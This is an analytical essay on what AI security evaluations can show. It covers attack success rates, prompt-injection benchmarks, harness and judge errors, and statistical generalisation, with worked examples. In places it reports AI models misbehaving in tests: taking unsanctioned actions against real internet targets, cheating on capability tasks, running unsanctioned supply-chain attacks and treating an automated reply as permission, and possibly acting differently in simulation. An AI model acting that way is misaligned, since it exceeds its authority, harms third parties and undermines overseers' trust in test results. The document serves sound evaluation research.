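# What Security Evaluations Can and Cannot Show: Observations, Inferences, Predictions and Normative Statements

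## The four kinds of statement in a security report

A security evaluation of an AI system is a test in which people attack the system under conditions they control to see how well it withstands the attacks. Developers run these tests before they release a model, companies run them before they connect a product to their own data, and several governments have set up institutes to run them. Most of the systems tested are large language models or products that contain one, such as chatbots, coding agents, and assistants that read and send mail. These systems follow instructions in ordinary language, so an attacker can sometimes do with a well-chosen sentence what used to require a flaw in the code.

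The tests come in two broad forms, benchmarks and red teaming. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring rule, which anyone can run on different systems. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) lists the parts of the classic kind: a problem to solve, a dataset with a portion held back for evaluation, a metric, and a public leaderboard. In red teaming, which is less standardized, people or other AI models play the attacker and look for ways to make the system misbehave. Red teams traditionally reported a list of weaknesses and of tricks that worked. They increasingly report a number, as a team at Microsoft notes in *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), a paper on how meaningful such numbers are.

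The number is usually an attack success rate, which is the share of attack goals in a test that a person or program judged to have been achieved. Because the rate counts goals rather than attempts, many studies record a success if a team tries one goal fifty times and succeeds once. The threat model describes the attackers and their goals, access, knowledge and resources. The harness is the software that delivers the attacks, runs the system under test and records the results. The judge decides whether an attack succeeded, and may be a person, a simple rule such as a keyword search, or another language model.

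In an invented case, a company has an assistant that reads a user's incoming mail and can act on it. An attacker with no access to the assistant can send the user a message containing a hidden instruction, hoping the assistant will obey it (security researchers call this indirect prompt injection). An evaluation team writes 500 such messages. The harness gives each one to the assistant once, and an automated judge counts 5 successful attacks, so the attack success rate is 1.0%.

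### Four sentences about one result

People use that 1.0% to make four kinds of statement, often within one paragraph. An observation is a statement about what happened in the team's runs under the recorded conditions. An inference extends the observed result to untested cases of the same kind, or to a property of the system. A prediction is a statement about what will happen in a named deployment over a named period. A normative statement is a judgment that the system is acceptable, adequate or lawful, and it requires a standard as well as facts.

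Readers can tell the four kinds of statement apart by asking what would show a statement to be false and what they must know beyond the test log (the harness's record of the runs) before they can believe it.

| Kind | A sentence about the assistant | What would show it false | What one must know beyond the log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observation | "The judge counted 5 successful attacks in 500 runs." | A recount that gives another number | Only that the harness worked and the log is complete |
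| Inference | "The assistant obeys about one in a hundred hidden instructions of this kind." | A fresh batch of similar messages with a clearly different rate | Where the 500 messages came from, and how often the judge errs |
| Prediction | "Between January and March, hidden instructions will cause fewer than ten leaks of mail at this company." | Ten leaks by the end of March | Who will attack, how often and how; what the assistant has permission to do there; what will change in the meantime |
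| Normative statement | "The assistant is secure enough to give to all staff." | Facts that fall short of the standard, or a good reason to reject the standard | How much harm is tolerable, to whom, and who has the authority to decide |

The observation in the table is deliberately modest. "Five attacks succeeded" would also be an observation, since it concerns only those 500 runs, but it is a slightly stronger claim because the judge may have counted a harmless reply as a success or missed a real one. Someone would have to read the transcripts to find out.

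The log alone does not fully support the inference, and more of the same log doesn't necessarily help. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, explains why with a puzzle from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Every emerald examined so far fits the description "green", but it equally fits a contrived description on which emeralds first examined after some future date will turn out blue. In the same way, the email result fits both "the assistant resists most hidden instructions" and "the assistant resists most hidden instructions of the sort this team thought of writing". Both descriptions fit all 500 messages, but they support different predictions about a 501st message written by someone outside the team.

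A prediction depends on things that no test contained, such as the company's actual attackers and staff. It can also be checked later. At the end of March, somebody can count the leaks that came to light and compare them with the prediction. Something similar happened to vendors of legal-research tools. They advertised their products as free of hallucination (invented facts and citations) based on how they had built them, but a preregistered evaluation, which Reynolds cites, later measured hallucination on more than 17% of queries.

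A bakery manager and a hospital manager may agree on all the facts, including how many leaks to expect, and still disagree about whether to release the assistant. More testing won't settle the disagreement, because they are applying different standards. "The assistant complies with the law" is also a normative statement, but its standard is set by a statute instead of the company's own tolerance for leaks.

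The grammar of a sentence doesn't reliably show which kind of statement it is. "The assistant has an attack success rate of 1%" could be shorthand for the count of successful attacks in the test, or it could describe a lasting property of the assistant, like the boiling point of a liquid. Readers will usually assume it describes a lasting property. Most reports use one term for both, so Chouldechova and colleagues use "estimate" for the observed rate and "estimand" for the quantity in the world that it is meant to estimate. A writer who has only the estimate should use the past tense and say how many runs there were.

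### Where the division comes from

Chouldechova and colleagues provide the nearest model for it when they compare red teaming to medicine. They imagine researchers who try two jailbreaks (techniques for getting a model to comply with requests it should refuse) on the same system and obtain success rates of 0.65 and 0.40. Is the first jailbreak better? They then imagine a randomised trial in which 65% of patients on a new treatment are alive after three years, compared with 40% on the standard one.

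"More of the treated patients survived" is an uncontroversial descriptive claim. "The treatment would raise survival among patients at large" is an inferential claim. It uses the two percentages to estimate two quantities that no one can observe directly, so it needs at least a significance test. "The treatment is superior" is an evaluative claim. It can be wrong even when the inference is sound, because "superior" may need to mean more than better three-year survival. The treatment might have terrible side effects, or cost so much that few patients get it.

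Observations and inferences correspond closely to the scheme's descriptive and inferential claims, but normative statements and predictions fit less well. A normative statement such as "secure enough to give to all staff" sets a threshold, while "superior" depends on what one counts as merit but sets none. The scheme has no separate category for predictions, so a claim about next year's patients would presumably count as "inferential".

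The other ancestor is educational testing, where people have argued for about a century about what a score means. The measurement theorist Michael Kane describes the route from a test performance to a decision as a chain of inferences. Cook and Hatala (2016), in *Validation of educational assessments*, describe the four usual inferences for people who train doctors. Suppose a trainee carries out a procedure on a simulator. The examiner's mark has to capture what the trainee did (scoring). The combined marks from several such exercises have to reflect performance across everything the test is meant to cover (generalisation). Test performance has to reflect performance with real patients (extrapolation). And that performance has to be a rational basis for a decision, such as letting the trainee practise unsupervised (decision). Any of these inferences may be unjustified even if the others are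 sound.

The email test fits Kane's scheme fairly well. Scoring is the judge's verdict on each run, generalisation goes from the 500 messages to others like them, extrapolation goes from the harness to the company's mailboxes, and the decision is whether to release. One difference is that Kane counts scoring as an inference, because a mark can misrepresent a performance, while the four-part division treats it as part of the observation, to be checked by asking how good the judge was. The other is that extrapolation is about real life in general, whereas a prediction names the place and the dates. Without dates, almost no outcome would count against the prediction.

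None of this is an agreed standard, and the four-part division is best treated as a working tool. Kane called his links examples and "not a checklist", as Raymond, Dai and McAllister (2024) point out in *The interpretation-use argument*. Language testers routinely add a step before scoring to establish what the test should cover, and another after generalisation to ask whether the intended skill explains the scores. They also separate the decision from its consequences. Freiesleben and Zezulka use five inferences. Their "extrapolation" goes from one benchmark to other benchmarks rather than to real life, and they call the step from there to the task in general "conceptualization".

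"Prediction" is just as ambiguous. In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) use "statistical prediction" for the claim that a system which correctly answers 60% of the questions in a standardised set will probably do about as well on others from that set. Under the definitions above, this is an inference, because it names no deployment and no period. They use "forecasting" differently, for claims about what future models will be able to do. It is therefore better to classify a statement by the support it would need than by its label.

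Assessing the steps separately shows where their results differ, which a single overall grade would hide. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026), which builds a quality-adjusted price index for AI services, includes a preregistered audit that applies Kane's chain to benchmark scores and reports a separate result for each link. Scoring fails. The pattern is consistent with some models having been trained on the test material, although models from different years also differ in other ways. Generalisation is not established. Extrapolation passes, since estimated capability rises with release date across 757 models and tracks two outside criteria.

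It is less obvious what to do with a chain whose later links hold and whose first does not. Freiesleben and Zezulka take up Kane's comparison with the spans of a bridge, where one failed span may be enough to close it. Reynolds adds a condition that is easy to overlook: the spans have to meet. In his notation,

$$\mathrm{Warr}(C_1) \wedge \mathrm{Warr}(C_2) \not\Rightarrow \mathrm{Warr}(C_2 \circ C_1),$$

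which is to say that good grounds for one inference and good grounds for another do not add up to good grounds for the two in sequence. One study may show how well a bare model answers legal questions about a text that it has in front of it. Another may show how good a firm's memos are after a search tool has supplied the sources and a lawyer has corrected the draft. Both concern "legal work", and neither supplies a premise for the other.

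### Validity belongs to the claim

If one test result can be used to support four kinds of statement, the question "is this a valid test?" can have more than one answer. Kane argues in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores* (2013) that we validate an interpretation or use of test scores, by evaluating how plausible the claims based on those scores are. The professional standards of the American educational and psychological associations similarly define validity as the degree to which evidence and theory support an interpretation of scores for a proposed use. Shepard (2016) calls this the consensus definition. Under this definition, validity is a matter of degree, and a test can be valid for one claim but not for another.

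For example, the blood test for prostate-specific antigen is highly reliable, and its results are strongly associated with prostate cancer. Cook and Hatala recount that doctors have nonetheless largely stopped recommending it for screening, because the level is often high in men without cancer and the result leads to needless biopsies. But after treatment for a known cancer, the same laboratory procedure provides a useful marker of the disease.

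Something similar happened with ImageNet, for years the main benchmark in image recognition. Freiesleben and Zezulka report that when researchers rebuilt it by the original procedure, models did about 11% to 14% worse on the new pictures, but their ranking stayed the same. ImageNet scores were therefore decent evidence of which model was better, but poor evidence of how often a model would err on pictures from elsewhere. Likewise, the email test's "5 of 500" may be perfectly good support for a claim about these messages but very weak support for one about next spring.

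A rival tradition treats validity as a property of the instrument, which is valid if it measures what it should. Freiesleben and Zezulka regard the two accounts as complementary. Cizek, in *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use*, objects that the consensus definition combines two incompatible concerns, whether a score means what people say it means and whether they should use it for a given purpose. The objection has some force, and it is a good reason to keep inferences and normative statements apart, however one defines validity.

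For finding out where a claim has gone wrong, the most practical device comes from political science by way of Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, a paper on how to measure generative AI. It distinguishes four levels:

- The background concept is the broad and often contested idea that people have in mind. For the assistant this is something like "security against hostile email".
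- The systematised concept is an explicit definition that ties the idea to things one can observe, for instance "the assistant takes an action that the hidden instruction demanded and the user did not request".
- The instrument is whatever produces the numbers, here the harness, the automated judge, its guidelines and the rule for adding up.
- The measurement is the result: 5 of 500.

Disputes about the definition are conceptual. Suppose the assistant ignores a hidden instruction but repeats it in a summary, where the user might act on it. The company's security staff, and perhaps its users, can decide whether that should count as a successful attack without reading any code. Disputes about whether the judge reliably spots successful attacks are operational, and settling them requires different people and different evidence. Wallach and colleagues complain that machine-learning researchers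 tend to go straight from the background concept to the instrument, which leaves the definition implicit in the software. They add that an instrument found valid enough in one context needs to be examined again in the next, which brings their way of speaking about valid instruments close to Kane's.

Chouldechova and colleagues, some of whom also worked on that paper, apply the scheme to attacks. Their systematised level is a threat model in three parts: a precise criterion of success, a distribution over the goals that attackers pursue, and the conditions under which they work. The judge is only a proxy for the criterion, and the test prompts are only a sample used to represent the distribution. They use a deliberately silly example to show that a precise criterion can be meaningless. If misbehaviour were defined as any reply containing the word "hibiscus", an evaluator could measure it flawlessly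 and still learn nothing about safety.

Chouldechova and colleagues also give a real example, of a kind that is probably more common. One large study had put 160 supposedly harmful prompts to several models and reported success rates above 0.80 for political activities on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, despite OpenAI's ban on such uses. Chouldechova and colleagues went through the ten prompts in that category and found that answering one would clearly break OpenAI's policy, seven were borderline, and answering the other two clearly wouldn't break it. The models did answer, so the count may well have been right, but the claim about forbidden behaviour failed because most of the prompts didn't clearly ask for any.

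Wallach and colleagues acknowledge that the four levels leave out which population the test cases come from and how they were selected. An inference from the 500 messages to other messages depends on both.

### "Vulnerable" and "robust"

These two words look like opposites that the same test could decide between. They need very different amounts of evidence.

Suppose that one of the 5 successful messages made the assistant forward a private file. A team member confirms this in the transcript, then resends the message to the same version with the same settings, and the assistant forwards the file again. This establishes "the assistant is vulnerable to hidden instructions" for the tested configuration. The statement is still an inference, since it ascribes a property to the system, but it is a small one that needs no sample or statistics, and the 495 failures don't weaken it. Barnett and Thiergart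 say that a task a system has completed conclusively establishes a lower bound on what it can do. Chouldechova and colleagues likewise exempt red teaming that serves as an "existence proof" from most of their criticism, because it doesn't try to measure a rate.

The second run is needed because automated judges make mistakes and a language model may respond differently to the same input. Even a reproduced success does not show how often such attacks work, or whether this one would still work at a company that does not allow the assistant to forward files. "Vulnerable in our deployment" is therefore a further claim, and "too vulnerable to use" is a normative one.

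"495 of the 500 messages failed" is an observation. "The assistant is robust" also covers messages that nobody has sent yet, though it sounds like a report of the same runs. Barnett and Thiergart argue that failing to find a capability is not strong evidence of its absence, because evaluators have no principled way to tell whether they have got the most out of a system. Their best example is CyberSecEval 2, a benchmark on which GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of a class of software flaws called buffer overflows. Project Naptime then gave the same model better tools and a better procedure, and it exploited 71% in one attempt and all of them when allowed several.

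That example is about what a model can do, not what it can withstand, but the same reasoning applies, because a low count may reflect the testers' limits. Barnett and Thiergart allow an exception for the misuse of existing models. If evaluators were better than the attackers at finding weaknesses, their failure to find any would be informative. So 495 failed messages from a skilled team are some evidence of robustness, and better evidence than 495 from a careless team. They still don't justify calling a system "robust" without qualification, because attackers can study a defence and change their methods. For the same reason, no test shows that a system is secure.

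Calling the assistant "robust" also implies a threshold, since it obeyed 5 hostile messages and the writer has judged that to be few enough. Somebody could at least test a more specific claim, such as "robust against instructions of this type, from senders who know nothing about the assistant's defences, in about 99 cases out of 100", and find it false.

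## Recording what the test observed

"The judge counted 5 successful attacks in 500 runs" is true if the harness worked and the log is complete, but it is nearly useless on its own because a reader can't tell which version of the assistant the team attacked, which protections were on, or what the hidden instructions were. If a second team repeats the test and counts 40, readers won't know whether the assistant got worse or the second test was harder.

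Chouldechova and colleagues describe a statement of this kind as a summary of particular attacks, system configurations, outputs and judgments of success. All of these belong in the record, because a change to any of them makes it a different test. For the email assistant the entries would look something like this:

| Item | Entry for the email test | Why it affects the count |
|---|---|---|
| System version and settings | The assistant's version, the model inside it, the developer's standing instructions, the sampling settings | The next version may treat the same message differently |
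| Safeguards | Which filters and confirmation steps were on, and which were off | A filter might have stopped a message that succeeded in the test |
| Tools and permissions | What the assistant could do, such as read, send and forward mail | An assistant that can't forward mail can't leak a file by forwarding it |
| Threat model | An outsider who can send mail and knows nothing about the defences | Someone who knows the defences could write better attacks |
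| Attack set | The 500 messages, who wrote them and what they demanded | Some demands are easier to resist than others |
| Trial unit | One message in a fresh session | Messages that share a session can affect one another |
| Attempts | One per message | More attempts give more chances to succeed |
| Judge | The judge model, its instructions and the definition of success | A looser definition gives a higher count |
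| Numerator and denominator | 5 judged successes; 500 runs started, 500 finished, none excluded | Leaving out broken runs changes the rate |

The entry for safeguards needs particular care because evaluators often switch safeguards off to find out what a model is capable of. They leave them on when they want to know what an attacker would meet in practice. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, switched them off for a test it published in December 2026. In that test, two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, took control of a simulated company network called Zero Energy in every run they completed.

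Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists the test conditions that AISI disclosed. The models' safeguards were off. The machines on the network had automated protection, but no person or AI was responding to alarms. One Windows security feature was off because it worked badly inside the simulation, and the software patches dated from before September 2026. AISI had designed the test to begin outside the protected network, but a mistake in the router's configuration let the models reach internal systems more easily than intended. A description copied from the design document would therefore have been false.

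The same test shows why a report may need to explain its denominator. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 of 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in 11 of 11, and that an unrelated infrastructure problem cut short one other GPT-6 Astra run. GPT-6 Astra's result can therefore be accurately described as 11 of 11 completed runs or 11 of 12 started runs. A reader who has the numbers of successes, completed runs and started runs can choose which description to use.

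The trial unit is a separate source of confusion. In an earlier test, AISI ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times across several models. In 10 of those runs, or 8%, an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, an average of 0.16 per run, which is easy to misread as 16% of runs. The 8% is also pooled across models and does not describe any one of them, since 17 of the 19 actions came from Anthropic's Mythos 5.

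The record should also include the instructions the agents received. OpenAI adds that the agents in the same test had internet access but no explicit instructions on how they could and could not use it. AISI regards this lack of instructions as a possible contributing cause. Without that detail, "the agent broke the rules" makes the event seem simpler than it was.

The number of attempts per prompt can affect the measured success rate more than any other factor. Chouldechova and colleagues discuss a study that took 392 responses for each harmful prompt. In their slightly simplified account of its scoring, the study counted a success if at least one response qualified. Under that rule, a prompt that works once in a hundred tries would succeed about 98% of the time.

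### When the harness is wrong

A team can fill in every row of the table and still publish a false observation if the harness did not do what the team believes it did. Shaw (2026), in *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation*, audited a benchmark for indirect prompt injection and found four defects by comparing the source code with the data. None of the defects caused a crash or an absurd result.

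The first was that the harness never inserted most of the attacks. It placed a hidden instruction in the agent's environment only if a free-text field naming the data's source matched one of four exact phrases. Otherwise it inserted nothing and gave no warning, but still ran the scenario and counted it as an attack. This happened to 39 of the 43 attacks. In those runs the agent saw only the default content already in the shared environment, so a suite meant to contain varied attacks mostly repeated a single one.

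Shaw doesn't give a corrected success rate for this defect, because an attack that never arrived leaves no behaviour to rescore. But if the same share of the 500 emails had lost their hidden instructions, and all 5 successes came from the rest, the email team's success rate would be 5 in 45 (11%) instead of 5 in 500 (1%).

The second defect was that the harness scored an attack as successful whenever the agent used the tool the attacker wanted it to use, regardless of what the agent did with it. For example, if the user asks for one database query and the hidden instruction asks for another, the harness marks the agent as compromised even if it ignores the attacker and runs only the user's query. Shaw scored 258 recorded runs twice, first by the name of the tool and then by what the agent had done with it. The attack success rate fell from 21.7% (56 runs) to 1.2% (3 runs).

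This is the most convincing number in the audit because the runs were identical and only the scoring rule changed. But the 258 runs cover two models, with and without defences, so the number isn't the success rate of any particular system.

The third defect affected the measurement of how often a defence blocked legitimate actions. All the scenarios shared one small set of emails, files and database entries, so many harmless tasks failed because a file didn't exist. The harness counted these failures as false rejections by the defence. The error came to light because an agent with no defence also had a high false rejection rate. Correcting it over 282 harmless runs reduced the rate from 10.3% to 6.7%. The correction also showed that an earlier report was wrong to describe the model gemma4:12b as unable to use tools. In a suitable environment, the model completed all ten simple tool tasks.

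The fourth defect was that the harness saved only overall percentages, with no record of what the agent did in each run. This made the other defects hard to find, because nobody could recompute the published figures or see from the reports that anything was wrong. Some of the statistics had been back-calculated from rounded percentages.

Shaw then built a new harness and retested llama3.1:8b, a small open model whose reported attack success rate under the old harness was 62.8%. The model obeyed none of the 43 hidden instructions. It opened the content containing the instruction in 41 of the 43 runs and finished the ordinary part of the task in 72% of them, so it wasn't simply failing to act. Shaw concludes that the reported vulnerability does not appear under a valid harness, but explicitly does not conclude that the model is safe.

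Even the first conclusion needs some care because, unlike the rescoring of the 258 runs, this comparison changes the attacks as well as the scoring. The old harness repeatedly delivered one crude instruction, while the new one delivered 43 subtler ones. Some of the original successes may have been real, but there is no way to tell without a log of those runs. The audit also covers only one benchmark, and Shaw says the most valuable next step is to survey how common the same defects are elsewhere.

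Shaw's harness does not start if it can't place an attack where the agent will read it. It defines success by what the agent did with a tool, gives each scenario its own files and mail, and saves a full record of every run. A team that can't rebuild its harness can at least run a few dummy agents through it. A dummy that obeys every instruction should fail every security test, so it would have exposed the 39 missing attacks at once. The scoring by tool name would have been exposed by a dummy that carries out only the user's task, because that dummy should resist every attack.

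Testing a dummy agent that does nothing is also useful. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) cites a study of ten popular agent benchmarks, which found that agents that did nothing passed 38% of the airline-booking tasks in one of them. In a security test, a do-nothing agent will usually get a perfect score, so its result shows how well a useless assistant can score when the harness counts only attacks.

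A recorded success can be misleading even when the harness works. In AISI's tests of hacking ability, models must find a hidden string, and finding it counts as solving the task. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.4 cheated in 67 of 475 such runs by using shortcuts or actions that the rules prohibited. The observation in these cases is that the model produced the string, and whether it solved the task as intended depends on how it found the string.

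### What a recorded success is evidence of

Even if the harness delivers every attack and scores it by the right rule, a verdict may not show whether the model itself was susceptible to the attack. *Attributing Security Outcomes in LLM-Agent Evaluations* (Bounite and Iklassov, 2026) tested how far verdicts can be read as facts about the model on a public benchmark called Agent Security Bench.

The test uses a fixed set of 400 cases. Each case gives an AI agent a job, such as financial analyst or medical adviser, and two ordinary tools. It also offers the agent a third tool that belongs to the attacker, along with a hidden instruction to use it. If the agent calls the attacker's tool, the tool returns a fixed piece of text. The scorer records a successful attack if that text appears in the transcript, and a failed attack otherwise.

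Bounite and Iklassov then changed details that a security claim would not mention. One was the hash seed, a random number that Python generates when a program starts and uses for internal bookkeeping. All seven open models they tested gave identical verdicts when rerun with the same seed on the same server, but with a different seed, Llama-3.1-8B (from the same family as Shaw's small model) changed its verdict on 14% of the cases on average, and on up to 17%.

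Most of this did not show in the overall success rate, which changed by at most 5 percentage points for any model because some attacks began to succeed while others began to fail.

The cause was the order of the tools. The benchmark passed the tool names through a Python set, which has no fixed order, so the seed determined whether the attacker's tool came first or last in the agent's list. Across 20,770 pairs of runs of the same case under two seeds, the verdict changed in 1,313 pairs, but in none of the 5,439 pairs where the tools were in the same order. Another benchmark, InjecAgent, lists its tools in a fixed order, and a new seed changed none of 397 verdicts there.

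Sorting the tools alphabetically makes the results repeatable but not neutral. Every attacker tool's name in the benchmark begins with a capital letter, while the ordinary tools' names are in lower case. Computers conventionally sort capitals first, so the attacker's tool is always at the top. In that order, 193 of the 400 attacks on Llama-3.1-8B succeeded, compared with 118 when the order was reversed.

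One recorded success shows that the attack worked on this model with the tools in this order. It can't support the causal claim that the attack worked because the model trusts tools of this kind, since the same model may resist the same attack when the list is reversed. Which overall figure to use depends on the threat model. If attackers can choose where their tool appears, the relevant rate is 48.2%, the rate for the worst order. If they can't, Bounite and Iklassov suggest shuffling the tools separately for each case, recording the key that produced the shuffle, and averaging over several keys. The average over twelve keys was 38.1%.

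The choice of seed also affects measurements of defences. One defence, which repeats the user's task after every tool result, lowered this model's attack success rate by 4.5 points under one seed and 1.8 under another. Under the strictest test, a defence counts as having an effect only if the drop exceeds the combined share of verdicts that a new seed changes with and without the defence. That share was 25.8 points here, so the defence failed the test. The test is deliberately severe, but in runs with and without the defence under the same eight fresh shuffles, the attack success rate was lower with the defence each time, by 4.8 points on average.

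Recorded failures are at least as ambiguous. The scorer has only two verdicts, so it counts a crashed run as a failed attack. In four of the authors' runs, the server rejected every request because of a formatting problem, so no model received anything, but the benchmark still reported an attack success rate of 0%.

A partial breakdown is harder to notice. With a defence that puts markers around the user's task, the server rejected between 64 and 71 of the 400 cases for the model Mistral-Nemo-12B. The benchmark reported an attack success rate of 30.0%, almost the same as the 30.5% without the defence. But on the 320 cases that reached the model in every run, attacks succeeded 35.6% of the time with the defence and 30.3% without it. Bounite and Iklassov therefore add a third verdict, "inconclusive", for runs that measured nothing.

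An agent can also avoid an attack by not acting. On the same model, a warning wrapped around the task stopped 110 attacks that had succeeded without it, but in 76 of those cases the agent only described a plan and made no tool calls. The attacks did fail, so the count is correct, but it would be wrong to say that the agent recognised the attack in most of them. The warning also seems to have helped when the agent still acted, since the attack success rate in those cases fell from 32.8% to 11.9%.

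Recording how many runs included at least one action lets readers tell these outcomes apart. In an extreme case, Shaw classed a model's security as unmeasurable because the model couldn't make a valid tool call in any of ten trivial tasks.

The findings about the seed apply most directly to open models on servers the evaluator controls. When Bounite and Iklassov tested two of Google's models over the internet, repeating the same run changed 13.8% of the verdicts for one and 8.1% for the other. They could not distinguish any effect of the seed from that variation. An evaluator who tests a commercial model can still repeat the same run a few times and report how often the verdict changes.

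### How often the judge is wrong

The email team's count also depends on how often its automated judge is wrong. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of successful attacks that the judge marks as successes, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of failed attacks that it marks as successes. Both rates depend on an agreed definition of success. If nobody has decided whether repeating a hidden instruction in a summary counts as a success, neither rate has a definite value.

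Let $\alpha$ be the true attack success rate. A run can receive the verdict "success" in two ways. Either the attack really succeeded and the judge noticed, which happens in a share $\mathrm{TPR} \times \alpha$ of runs, or it failed and the judge raised a false alarm, which happens in a share $\mathrm{FPR} \times (1 - \alpha)$. Chouldechova and colleagues add the two to get the rate that the judge will report on average:

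$$\text{expected measured rate} = \mathrm{TPR} \times \alpha + \mathrm{FPR} \times (1 - \alpha).$$

Solving for $\alpha$, and putting the measured rate $m$ in place of its expected value, gives an estimate of the true rate:

$$\hat{\alpha} = \frac{m - \mathrm{FPR}}{\mathrm{TPR} - \mathrm{FPR}}.$$

Suppose the email team's judge has a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.005. It catches nine real successes in ten and raises a false alarm on one failed attack in 200, which sounds like a good judge. The measured rate was 0.010, so

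$$\hat{\alpha} = \frac{0.010 - 0.005}{0.90 - 0.005} \approx 0.0056,$$

or about 0.56%. The 5 recorded successes correspond to roughly 2.5 real ones and 2.5 false alarms. The false alarms make up half the count because nearly all the attacks failed, and even a tiny error rate produces several mistakes when it applies to almost 500 runs.

The corrected estimate is sensitive to the FPR. It would be 1.1% if the FPR were zero, and 0% if the FPR were 0.01. At any higher FPR, the formula gives a negative rate, which would mean that the error rates are wrong for this test or that chance produced unusually few flags. Measuring an FPR this small precisely requires checking many failed attacks by hand. If the FPR is 0.005, a person who reviews 200 failed attacks should expect to find one false alarm, but could easily find none or three.

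For that reason the 0.56% shouldn't replace the count in the record. It is an inference, and it assumes that the judge errs as often on these messages as it did on whatever material the team used to measure its errors. The observation is still "the judge counted 5 successful attacks in 500 runs", with the judge's error rates and their source beside it. (How much the rate might vary in another 500 messages is a separate question.)

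With only five recorded successes, reading their transcripts is easier and better than using a formula, and it settles which of the five are real. It won't reveal successes that the judge missed, so somebody should also read a random sample of the other 495 transcripts.

The formula applies to one attempt per goal. If a team tries each goal fifty times and counts it as achieved when the judge marks any attempt successful, each attempt adds another chance of a false positive. With an FPR of 0.005 and independent errors, the team would wrongly count about 22% of the goals the attacker never achieved.

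Judges also make some kinds of mistake more than others. Chouldechova and colleagues mention one that marked replies as harmful when they contained only an end-of-text marker. A judge may err at different rates on two systems, which complicates comparisons between them. The order of the evidence can also affect a judge's decision. Bounite and Iklassov asked seven language models to approve or block an agent's proposed actions, and showed them the same evidence in different orders. Six of the seven changed their decision on between 17% and 91% of 98 proposals. Scoring attacks is a different task, but those judges are language models too, so a team should check whether its own has this weakness.

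Many researchers publish too little for readers to check any of this. In Caban's survey of 55 papers on evaluating agents, 26 gave no measure of how far two raters agree beyond chance. Caban chose the papers to illustrate particular problems, so the proportion may not hold for the whole field.

### A real observation with its conditions

AISI published an evaluation on 28 September 2026. Its summary states that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra conducts unsanctioned supply-chain attack activity more often than earlier OpenAI models. A supply-chain attack reaches its target through software that the target relies on. "Unsanctioned" means outside the scope of the security test the model had been given.

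Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed a supply chain attack in 29.2% of its runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 in none. AISI tested Astra before its public release. OpenAI's cyber classifiers, separate programs designed to block such attacks, were off. The attacks took place in a simulation, so no real system was at risk. Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* adds that the environment had no internet access and that the model first received a summary of earlier failed attempts.

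Both outlets say that the cyber classifiers were off for Astra, but neither says whether they were off for Sol. AISI had switched them off for Sol in a different evaluation, the earlier test with 122 runs, so it may well have done so again. If they were on for Sol this time, they could account for part of the gap. A careful writer would attach "with the cyber classifiers off" to Astra's 29.2% and leave Sol's setting unspecified.

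Help Net Security also gives percentages without counts. A rate of 29.2% could come from 7 runs in 24, 28 in 96 or 292 in 1,000, which would be very different amounts of evidence.

Some test conditions affect what "unsanctioned" means here. Astra often asked for permission before it attacked, and an automated reply told it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this as approval, including when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. Sol and GPT-5.5 never asked. When AISI reworded the instructions to explicitly limit the scope to the local systems they listed, Astra still occasionally completed an attack. Reports of the 29.2% figure should therefore include the instructions that produced it.

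The words "in simulation" also need to stay. AISI regards simulation awareness as the main limitation of the result, because the model may have noticed signs that its surroundings were artificial and behaved differently. Drawing on its review of the transcripts and on earlier incidents, not on the count alone, AISI cautiously infers that the model could possibly attempt the same thing outside a simulation.

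OpenAI reported what looks like the opposite result, that Astra is better than Sol at staying within its authorised scope. It based this on a simulation of more than 54,000 internal tasks for its coding agent, Codex. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that the simulation produced 34 flags of severity three or higher for Astra, compared with 73 for Sol.

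Both observations can be true because the tests differed. OpenAI replayed its own coding work, while AISI gave the models a security test and, at least in Astra's case, told the model about earlier failures. The claim that Astra exceeds its authority more often than Sol is true of AISI's runs and false of OpenAI's. Even in OpenAI's simulation, the order depends on which flags one counts, since Astra drew fewer than Sol overall but more for searching for credentials.

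## Generalising from the test cases to a rate

The company wants to use the email team's 500 test messages to estimate how often the assistant will obey hidden instructions that the team didn't write. The natural estimate is "about 1%", but it could be wrong for two reasons. Another 500 messages of the same kind would probably have produced a different count, and the attacks that worry the company may not be of the same kind. Statistical formulas account well for variation between samples, but they do little to correct for differences between the test messages and those attacks.

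### A rate among which messages?

An evaluator has to define a rate before estimating it. For the email test, a workable definition is the probability that the judge would record a success if the team took one more message from some population of hostile messages and gave it once to the same version of the assistant under the same conditions. A good test record specifies every part of this definition except the population.

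Evaluators usually fill that gap with an assumption. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) suggests they assume that their questions are random draws from an infinite, unseen "super-population" of questions. If so, the share of successes in the test estimates the share in the super-population, and standard formulas give the likely size of the error.

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report for the US standards institute NIST, distinguishes two quantities that evaluators often confuse. Benchmark accuracy is a model's performance on the test's fixed set of questions, and generalized accuracy is its performance on all similar questions. Both are uncertain because a model may answer the same question differently next time, but generalized accuracy needs a wider interval because the estimate also depends on which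 questions were chosen for the test. The report notes that two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

The email team wrote its messages itself. It could not have sampled them from a list of all hostile emails, because nobody has one. This is normal. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models and found that 43.3% included items written by hand. Only 17.1% used any random sampling, including 7.0% that relied on it entirely, and 12.3% used only readily available data.

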